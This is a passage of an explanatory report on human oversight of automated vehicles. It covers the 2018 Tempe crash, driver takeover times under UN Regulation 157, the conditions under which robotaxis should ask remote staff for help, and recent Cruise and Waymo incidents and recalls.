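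### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The ADS was driving, and a safety driver sat alone behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

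| Time before impact | The ADS | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone is |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Classifies her variously as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
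| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages as the driver takes the wheel | Steers left, at 39 mph |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software did not account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers had occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

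Uber had added the one-second suppression to prevent violent braking for false alarms. It applied when avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or changing the deceleration at a rate of more than 5 m/s³. During that second, the ADS could check the hazard again or the safety driver could take over. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision, the ADS would not brake hard even to make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the ADS. Volvo's simulations suggested that the standard system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

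The design therefore depended on the safety driver at the moment it mattered most, but she was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight along the same stretch of road without incident.

An attentive driver could have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that the woman came into an attentive driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car came out of a curve. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The board allowed for different moments of detection and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

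The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. It said contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its safety drivers. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Its cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. The board described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to check a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Improving the software can therefore make the person watching it less effective.

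### Drivers who supervise their own cars

A Level 2 driver has the same job as a safety driver, but without the training or an employer's supervision. An industry estimate cited in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* put the share of new cars with partial automation at 60 per cent in 2025, so Level 2 driving is by far the most common form of continuous monitoring on the road.

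The NTSB had already found inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two Level 2 crashes. In May 2016, a Tesla in Williston, Florida, drove under a truck that was crossing the highway. In January 2018, another Tesla hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later examined a much larger set of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, and had analysed 467 in detail when it closed its investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. These figures show that drivers miss obvious hazards while supervising a Level 2 car, but not how often, because nobody records every time a driver notices and corrects an error. They also do not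 establish that the same people would have crashed less without Autopilot.

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with sensors in the steering wheel and cameras that track the face or eyes. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, assessed the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems and rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. A driver can get around a steering-wheel sensor by keeping one hand on the wheel while reading a phone in the other. An eye-tracking camera is harder to get around, but a driver can still look at the road while thinking about something else.

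Other researchers have tried giving drivers more to attend to. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* measured drivers' brain activity to test messages as a remedy for the monotony of partly automated driving. The idea fits Mackworth's result with the telephone, but drivers may start to ignore messages that arrive often enough to keep them alert.

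### The best case for monitoring

The Tempe crash is also evidence in favour of human monitoring. The software misread the scene for more than four seconds without giving a warning, yet any attentive person at the wheel would probably have understood it at once. Monitoring can catch errors that the ADS doesn't detect and therefore can't request help with.

Companies can also choose and train the people who do the monitoring. Uber later added a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the safety driver looks away for several seconds. It also required at least three weeks of training and limited safety drivers to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. These measures would have made it much harder to watch a video for a whole trip, but the performance of Mackworth's participants had declined well before two hours. More frequent breaks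 might help. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Training with frequent errors may help too. The National Academies cite several studies in which people who had practised with many signals did better than others, even after signals became rare. A company could therefore train its safety drivers on simulated failures. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it.

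Waymo has published unusually detailed figures on the collisions that trained safety drivers prevent. In 2020 it reviewed 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver, and counted 18 contacts with other road users or objects. It also simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over, and found another 29 contacts. Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. If the simulations are roughly right, the drivers prevented more collisions than occurred.

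The safety drivers were needed to prevent a collision 29 times in 6.1 million miles, or about once every 210,000 miles. A driver who covers 100 miles a shift would face such a case about once in 2,100 shifts, or nine years of full-time work. Safety drivers take over much more often for lesser reasons, which probably helps keep them alert, but these takeovers also become rarer as the software improves.

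A safety driver needs effective controls as well as attention. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, called a *safety monitor*, in the front passenger seat. The monitor had to notice errors as a safety driver would, but had no pedals and could not steer properly, so could do little more than stop the car. Tesla later put the monitor in the driver's seat for trips that included freeways. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced rides in Austin without a monitor in the car, and videos of some of those rides showed another Tesla following the robotaxi.

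An employee in a chase car is in a worse position than one in the passenger seat. The robotaxi blocks part of the view ahead, and the employee cannot grab its wheel. Even with a remote stop button, they would have to spot a problem from behind and send a command over a radio link. A chase car may still be useful for recovering a stranded vehicle or recording its behaviour. With the front seats empty, employees still monitored the robotaxi continuously, but from a place where they could do so less effectively.

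### The takeover request

Drivers of Level 3 cars do not have to keep watching while the car drives itself. Takeover requests are event-driven, like requests for remote assistance, but the person who answers a takeover request must drive.

The main international rule for such cars is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

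When the car approaches the end of its operational design domain, such as a motorway exit, it must send the request early enough for the driver to take over safely. For unexpected events, such as heavy rain or missing lane markings, it must send the request as soon as it detects the problem. The warning must become more intense within four seconds, and the ADS must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre immediately.

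An unresponsive driver therefore normally gets at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop. In that time the car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The ADS must handle whatever happens over that distance. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two kinds of evidence of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. If it has not, it gives a warning and, at most 15 seconds later, sends a takeover request. At Level 3, then, the car monitors the driver. Boredom does not affect this monitoring, but the evidence shows only that the driver is awake and present.

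### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, in which the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Another analysis, by Favarò and colleagues, covered 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues calculate an average reaction time of 1.14 seconds from its data. The data came from companies testing automated cars in California, whose drivers were trained and already watching the road. A Level 3 driver may be watching a film, so the average does not show that drivers react twice as fast on real roads.

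The conditions of the takeover also matter, as these results from three of the studies in the review show.

| Study | Situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Körber (2016) | Young drivers, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Körber (2016) | Young drivers, phone conversation, light traffic | 2.76 s | 0.88 s |
| Körber (2016) | Young drivers, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
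| Li (2018) | Young drivers, reading, no immediate danger | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Li (2018) | Older drivers, reading, no immediate danger | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |
| Yoon (2019) | Phone conversation, visual warning only | 2.56 s | 1.10 s |
| Yoon (2019) | Phone conversation, visual warning and vibration | 2.15 s | 0.91 s |

In Körber's experiment, heavy traffic added almost a second to the takeover time, while a phone conversation added less than a fifth of a second. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment that points the same way. Drivers faced either a moving pedestrian or a stationary crash scene. Before the hazard appeared, they had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory exercise. Each participant experienced every combination, and the researchers recorded skin conductance, heart rate and activity in the front of the brain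 as well as the driving.

The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the other task did. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crash scene, while their manoeuvres around the pedestrian were longer and more variable. A driver has to keep adjusting to someone who is walking, so a longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse. The result is a problem for any carmaker that judges readiness only by a camera pointed at the driver, because two equally alert people may need very different amounts of time depending on what is in front of the car.

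Takeover times are also skewed, with a long tail of drivers who need much more time than the average. Among Li's older readers, a time two standard deviations above the mean is 8.0 seconds, which is within the ten seconds of Regulation 157 but longer than the interval in many experiments. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, the car was travelling at 100 km/h and the request came seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before it would reach a collision ahead.

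The Delft participants were doing a demanding memory task when the request came, which imitates distracted driving fairly well. But each made nine takeovers, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started, so they knew to expect one soon. Someone who has let a car drive for 40 minutes and has not had a request for a month is likely to be slower.

Liang and colleagues find that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse again when that time is unnecessarily long. If a request comes very early, the driver may see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a margin. The idea is sensible, but the prediction would have to be accurate for the slowest drivers, whom the margin is meant to protect. Regulation 157's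 ten seconds would still be useful as a minimum.

### Hands on the wheel

All these figures depend on what researchers count as taking over. Some measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. This time varies little between situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. Liang and colleagues instead measure the time until the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering movement of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way.

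Takeover time measures the driver's first action, and the driver may not yet understand the situation, so a short time can be a sign of a bad takeover. A driver who brakes hard because an alarm has sounded records a short time even without knowing whether a truck is close behind. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with little time take over faster but perform worse, partly because they overreact.

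Driving can take much longer to return to normal. In a 2014 simulator study at the University of Leeds, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over control. That is much less than the quarter of an hour or more that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves, because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen. But it is more than three times the regulation's ten seconds. If a car hands over control at the entrance to a construction zone, the driver may have both hands on the wheel but not yet have worked out which lane is ending.

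A driver who uses Level 3 on every motorway trip also gets less practice at driving by hand, yet the ADS is most likely to return control when the weather or the road is difficult. Bainbridge's point about lost skills applies more directly to this driver than to a Level 2 driver, who at least keeps watching the traffic.

### Few Level 3 cars on the road

Carmakers have sold Level 3 systems only for narrow conditions. Mercedes-Benz received approval for its Drive Pilot system under Regulation 157 in December 2021. It first worked in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and a later version raised the limit to 95 km/h in Germany. BMW followed with a 60 km/h system in its 7 Series in 2024. According to press reports in early 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and BMW planned to drop its system too, because of high costs and weak demand. Both companies turned to more capable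 Level 2 systems, which work on more roads.

China moved the other way in December 2025, when its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars. The Changan car could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox car at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

Level 3 cars are commercially difficult partly because of their safety requirements. They need sensors and software good enough to drive safely for at least ten seconds after detecting a problem, and then to stop if nobody responds. This technology is expensive, and the buyer can look away only on some roads and at some speeds. Level 2 cars rely on the driver to detect errors, which is the part of the job that people do worst, but this makes the cars cheaper.

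Level 3 works better for problems that the ADS recognises in time, since the driver can rest and the car can stop without them. It does not protect against the kind of error that killed the woman in Tempe, where Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had sent a takeover request then, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have responded about a second and a half after the collision. Regulation 157 requires the car to brake by itself in an emergency, but the car can do so only if it recognises the danger. A person watching the road could have seen the woman almost four seconds before impact. A carmaker that lets drivers look away gives up the chance that they will spot a hazard the ADS has missed, so its ADS must miss fewer hazards than a bored driver would.

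## When the vehicle should ask for help

A Level 4 car has nobody at the wheel to notice what its software has missed, so a person learns of a problem only if something triggers a request for help.

### What sets off a request

The triggers differ mainly in what has to work before a person hears about the problem.

| Trigger | Example | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule for a type of scene | A car reaches a traffic light that has lost power and requests confirmation before crossing | The software recognises the type of scene |
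| Low confidence | The software cannot settle which lane a row of cones closes | The software's estimate of its own reliability is roughly right |
| No progress for a set time | A car has stood behind a delivery truck for a minute | A clock |
| A detected collision | Sensors register an impact | The sensors register it and the software classifies it |
| A rider's call | A passenger presses the help button | Somebody is aboard, awake and worried |
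| A call from police or a bystander | An officer scans the code on the car's door | Somebody is nearby and knows how to reach the company |

A timer that requests help when the car stops making progress is crude, but it works even if the software has misunderstood why the car is stuck. It doesn't help when the car keeps moving where it shouldn't, such as down a closed lane at 60 mph. Only calls from riders, police and bystanders are independent of the car's own perception and timing.

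The companies told Senator Markey in general terms when their vehicles ask for help. May Mobility's vehicles need approval for driving choices outside their pre-approved behaviour, which amounts to a fixed rule. Nuro's request help when they meet "uncertainty or unusual situations", and Motional's letter gives the example of atypical traffic controls at a pickup point. No company disclosed how low the software's confidence must fall, or how long a car must stand still, before the car sends a request.

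### Facts, interpretations and permissions

Many requests are for facts. The question about the cones has a right answer, which the road crew knows and an assistant can usually see on the video. Checking whether a car is empty is even simpler.

Interpretation is harder, because a police officer's raised palm may be meant for the robotaxi or for the van beside it, and its meaning depends on what the officer did a few seconds earlier. Waymo filed a recall over this kind of problem in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one of its cars followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then briefly lost sight of the officer, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.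 The car had apparently interpreted the directions correctly and then stopped following them. An assistant who could rewind the video would probably have known that the directions still applied, but the car would have had to treat losing sight of the officer as a reason to ask.

A vehicle may also need permission to depart from its normal driving rules. Waymo's cars do not usually cross private driveways, but Waymo describes a case on a blocked, narrow street where an assistant's guidance let a car use one to make room for a truck. In such a case, the car may detect reliably that the driveway is empty and wide enough but still not be authorized to use it. Better sensors would not solve this problem, so the company has to change the rule or keep a person available to grant exceptions.

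### Weighing the cost of asking

A simple calculation shows when a request is worthwhile. Suppose the vehicle has a reading of the scene, such as "the left lane is open", and can either act on it or ask a person. Let *p* be the chance that the vehicle's reading is wrong, *q* the chance that the human's answer is wrong, *C* the cost of asking and waiting, and *L* the cost of acting on an error. If the vehicle acts on its own reading, the expected cost is *pL*. If it asks, it pays *C* for certain and then runs the risk of a wrong answer, for an expected cost of *C* + *qL*. Asking is cheaper when *pL* > *C* + *qL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

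*p* > *q* + *C*/*L*

The costs can be in any common unit, such as dollars. The values below are invented, and *q* is 0.02 throughout.

| Situation | *C* | *L* | Ask if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error would block a quiet street for a while | 10 | 100 | 0.12 |
| An error would take the car into a work area | 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| The same error, but the car asks early and need not stop | 1 | 1,000 | 0.021 |
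| The same error, but the car must stop in a live freeway lane to wait | 200 | 1,000 | 0.22 |

A car with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong should ask for help at the work area, where the expected loss is 50 if it acts alone and 30 if it asks. It should drive on without asking on the quiet street, where the expected loss is 5 if it acts alone and 12 if it asks.

The threshold never falls below *q*, however severe the possible accident, because asking doesn't help if the person is as likely to be wrong as the car. The third row may explain why Waymo's cars request help even when they can confidently proceed, and why they resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. A request sent while the car is still rolling towards the cones takes a little staff time and causes almost no delay.

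On a freeway, asking early is difficult. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres during a five-second exchange. If the lane is closed, stopping with gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes another 141 metres. The car therefore has to recognise a possible closure nearly 300 metres ahead to get an answer and still stop comfortably.

The vehicle can also slow down while it is unsure. Waymo adopted this response after its first freeway recall of 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reported that its updated cars reduce speed when they detect a possible construction zone. Slowing has fewer drawbacks than stopping, so less doubt is needed to justify it.

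The rule treats every error as equally serious, although mistaking a closed lane for an open one can kill a road worker and the reverse mistake causes only a needless merge. It also assumes that the vehicle follows the human's answer. If the ADS could catch and reject half of the wrong answers, the effective *q* would be 0.01 and the threshold at the work area would fall from 0.03 to 0.02. The rule treats *C* as fixed, but *C* rises with every second of waiting and with the number of other vehicles in the queue. Finally, it gives the vehicle only two choices, while a real car can also wait, slow down or take another street.

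The most demanding assumption is that the software knows *p*.

### How software estimates its own error

Engineers first met this problem in machines that read text. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied a system that could decline to classify a character and leave it to some other process. His rule rejects a character if the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − *t*, where *t* depends on the losses assigned to an error and a rejection. If a correct reading carries no loss and the person who receives the rejected characters never errs, *t* is *C*/*L*, so Chow's *reject option* is the rule above with *q* set to zero.

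Chow assumed that the system knew the true probabilities, but a neural network produces numbers that look like probabilities and are often too high. A *calibrated* network is right in 97 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 97 per cent. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that modern image classifiers were overconfident and that a simple rescaling of their outputs corrected much of the error. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that calibration got worse as the test data moved further from the training data, even for networks that were well calibrated at the start. Groups of separately trained networks, whose disagreement is a sign of doubt, performed better on such data than most alternatives.

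This is a problem for a car, which most needs a reliable estimate in scenes unlike those in its training data. A company also needs about 1,100 labelled examples of the same kind of scene to confirm an error rate of 3 per cent to within one percentage point, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. It will have enough examples of parked trucks, but not of rare combinations such as a police-led funeral procession passing a burst water main.

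Chow's rule assumes that the person is equally reliable on every task. *Learning to defer* instead trains the software on both the correct answers and records of human answers. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the approach, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave it a firmer mathematical basis. In the second paper's version, the network has one extra output, "defer", and training rewards it for choosing that output when the human's recorded answer was right, so it learns where people are reliable. If assistants misread 1 per cent of gestures but 20 per cent of blurred night images, the threshold at the work area is 0.02 for a gesture and 0.21 for a night image.

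Robotaxi companies have suitable records. May Mobility keeps a database of its assistants' interactions, and Motional told Markey that it can use plans its staff have reviewed as training data to reduce the need for help. However, these records cover only scenes in which the car asked for help, so they contain no human answer for scenes in which the car was wrong and did not ask.

A third approach, *conformal prediction*, sets the cut-off from past performance. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A language model lists the possible actions and gives each a probability. The method, KnowNo, keeps every action whose probability is above the cut-off. The robot acts if only one action remains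 and asks for help if there are several.

To find the cut-off, the engineer collects *N* past scenes with known answers and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a permitted error rate ε, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 scenes and ε = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A car using the same method might give 0.78 to "the left lane is closed", 0.17 to "the right lane is closed" and 0.05 to "neither", so it would keep the first two options and ask for help.

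If new scenes resemble the past ones, the options that remain will include the right one at least 95 per cent of the time. In experiments, Ren and colleagues reached their target success rates with 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the comparison methods needed. The 95 per cent guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, and it holds on average over all scenes. For example, a car that interprets 99.9 per cent of ordinary scenes correctly but only half of construction zones would still be right 99.4 per cent of the time if one scene in a hundred were a construction zone.

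In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested a related method in simulated traffic, using several networks to score each possible path. When the scores differed too much to find a safe path, the car could consult an expert driver and learn from the answer. The method reduced overconfident errors in unfamiliar scenes, but it identified only some of those scenes as unfamiliar.

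*UncAD* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable its own map of the road is, including the lane boundaries, and prefers paths that remain safe if parts of the map are wrong. On recorded drives, this reduced collisions by up to 26 per cent and departures from the drivable area by up to 42 per cent. The improvement on a real road may be smaller, because the other vehicles in a recording cannot react to the planned path. The study also shows that a useful estimate of *p* need not lead to a request for help, because the car may be able to choose a path that is safe despite the uncertainty.

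In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, Kuhn and colleagues (2020) at the Technical University of Munich trained a network to predict failures using recordings from BMW test cars, including the moments before safety drivers took over. The network predicted failures up to seven seconds ahead with more than 85 per cent accuracy. This is promising because the network can learn to recognise situations in which the driving software was confident but a person still intervened.

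A network with 85 per cent accuracy would still request help far too often. Suppose that trouble follows one stretch of driving in every thousand, and that the network catches 85 per cent of these stretches and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others. In 100,000 stretches it would give 85 correct warnings and 14,985 false ones, so only about one warning in 177 would be correct. A company could use such warnings to slow the car down, but it could hardly call a person each time.

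### Confidently wrong

A vehicle will not request help if its software is confident in a wrong answer. If the software gives a closed lane a 99.9 per cent chance of being open, its estimate of *p* is 0.001, far below any threshold in the table. Lowering the threshold produces more requests about scenes that already look doubtful, but may still not produce one for the closed lane.

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had such a failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). In its recall filing the following month, Cruise said that the car's collision detection software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software responded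 to side impacts by pulling the car out of traffic.

The car had already stopped, so waiting would have done little harm, while moving could kill someone. With *C* = 10, *q* = 0.02 and *L* = 100,000, the threshold is 0.0201. The car should have stayed where it was unless its software calculated a probability of at least about 98 per cent that moving was safe. But software that classifies a crash as a side impact with high confidence would pass that test. In explaining the cause, Cruise attributed the pullover to the software and gave no indication that the car had waited for a person's approval. If the car alerted staff before it moved, the alert did not keep it in place.

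A fixed rule would have been safer here than a confidence threshold. The vehicle would have stayed still after any impact with a person until somebody had looked. Waymo's arrangement in February 2026 was different. Its collision alerts are meant to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm the collision, but the car pulls over "with or without this confirmation", according to McNamara's reply to Markey. Waymo may have other checks for a person under the car, though McNamara did not describe any.

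The construction-zone entries that led California to ban Waymo from freeways are a larger set of missed problems. Waymo's two freeway recalls of 2026 list 24 of these entries.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Did the same in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
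| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed-lane incidents |

According to Rivers, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly in the same months, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents.

It is not publicly known whether any of these cars requested help. Neither Waymo's filing on the spring entries nor the statements that Waymo and the DMV gave to the press in November mention any requests. One change listed in the filing is to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car has entered a freeway construction zone, so Waymo evidently thought that its assistants had been able to do too little at that point. Some cars may have requested help from assistants who lacked the tools to answer.

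Waymo attributed the May entries to two faults that call for different remedies. One was failing to recognise the construction zone, which is the confident error described above. The other was giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In that case, the software may have detected the cones but driven between them because it ranked another hazard as worse. Better uncertainty estimates would not have corrected that ranking.

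A flood recall earlier in the year involved a similar fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and "slow but not stop". A request for help triggered by the detection itself, whatever the planner then decided, could have brought in a person.

One passenger's account suggests that a car may show signs of trouble even when its software does not recognise the cause. Elliot Slade was in one of the Bay Area cars in May. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he recalls construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. If he was describing abrupt changes of plan, engineers could use those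 to trigger a request for help. But he was frightened, and Waymo has not published the car's data.

Slade could see the signs, and a rider's call is one of the triggers that do not depend on the software. But at freeway speed a call comes too late to stop the car before it enters the closure, and many cars have no passenger. In the incident on Interstate 280, police officers could also see what was wrong but were not in contact with anyone who could instruct the car. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates that incident to 6 November, the day after three cars entered the closure near Burlingame.

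The table shows that five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Cars that run the same software tend to misread the same scene in the same way, so a second car's confidence is weak evidence that the first was right. Once one car has entered a closure, a better remedy is for the company to make every other car avoid that stretch or request help before reaching it. The Phoenix closures were also planned in advance, so a schedule could have triggered a request for help without any car recognising a cone.

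Waymo made changes of this kind, and its filing mentions better identification of planned construction zones. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, although Freedom Bunker dates the cars' return in Phoenix to 29 July. The autumn entries followed, and the DMV noted that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. The pattern is similar with school buses. Federal investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations happened after Waymo had announced the remedy. Correcting known errors evidently does not make the software good at recognising new versions of them.

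Waymo is still working on a remedy for how its cars handle closed lanes, and it will apply to all 4,488 recalled vehicles. Meanwhile, the company will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News. This return to continuous monitoring is sensible because a car that misreads a closure may not request help.

### Needless requests

A well-designed car will often request help that turns out to be unnecessary. At a threshold of 0.03, the car would have been right without help in 97 of every 100 borderline cases. Given the costs in the example, the other three cases justify all 100 requests.

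Requests can also be frequent. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars began a remote assistance session every four to five miles on average, often before they were certain to need one. Waymo has not published its rate, but McNamara wrote that improvements to the ADS had "materially reduced" requests per mile. A request that the car resolves by itself can still be a useful precaution, and it does little harm if the car keeps moving and nobody else is waiting for an assistant.

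That second condition failed on the day of a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the company also had them request confirmation at some of these intersections. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Each request was reasonable by itself, but the rule behind them dated from the company's early deployment, when it had fewer cars and a large power cut would have produced fewer requests at once.

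Riders can also cause false alarms. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep while riding home late from a party and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. A camera cannot easily distinguish a sleeping passenger from one who has had a stroke, and neither can a person who speaks into the cabin and gets no reply.

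The rule for asking applies here too, with the fire service in place of the remote assistant. Suppose that one unresponsive rider in 500 is seriously ill, that sending a crew costs 500, that failing to send one to a sick rider costs a million, and that the crew never misjudges a rider's condition. The threshold for calling is 500 divided by a million, or 0.0005. The chance of illness is 0.002, which is above the threshold, so calling the fire service is right even though 499 of 500 calls will wake a healthy person.

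Before making an emergency call, a robotaxi company should try a louder voice, brighter cabin lights or a visit from its roadside staff, which would wake most sleepers and cost much less. The company has too little incentive to do so, because the city pays for the fire engine. Similarly, when a car blocks a street while it waits for advice, the drivers behind it bear most of *C*, so a company that counts only its own staff's time will set the threshold too low.

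### How the boundary moves

As the software improves, *p* falls for familiar scenes and the car stops requesting help with them. The clearest public example is Motional, where the share of remote interactions concerning unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 to about 6 per cent.

That fall is compatible with very different totals. Suppose there were 100 interactions in 2022, 90 about static obstacles and 10 about other things. If the others stayed at 10, obstacle cases must have fallen to about 0.6, and the total to fewer than 11. If the total stayed at 100, obstacle cases fell to 6 and the others rose to 94. Motional's explanation that its cars now avoid obstacles better makes a real reduction in such cases likely, but it does not establish how much human help the cars need per mile.

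A car that can get round a skip or a fallen branch by itself will mostly need help with more unusual situations, such as an emergency scene or an officer's gesture. People may also be less reliable in these situations, so *q* can rise as the easy requests disappear. An assistant's past accuracy on static obstacles would then be a poor guide to their accuracy on the remaining requests.

A company can also reduce requests without improving the car, by raising the threshold for asking or dropping a fixed rule that requires it. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo announced that it would refine its confirmation checks to suit its larger fleet. That may well be right, since its cars had crossed thousands of dark traffic signals. But outsiders can't tell whether a fleet makes fewer requests because its cars interpret situations better or because they are merely more confident. To tell, a regulator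 would need to know how often the cars made a mistake without asking for help. The companies' request logs don't contain that figure, so it has to come from collisions, police reports, safety drivers, and reviews of ordinary trips on which the car reported no problem.

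## What the human's answer is worth

When a vehicle asks a human for help, a wrong answer can lead it to do something it would not have done by itself. This happened to a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

### A wrong "No" in Austin

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop as well. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

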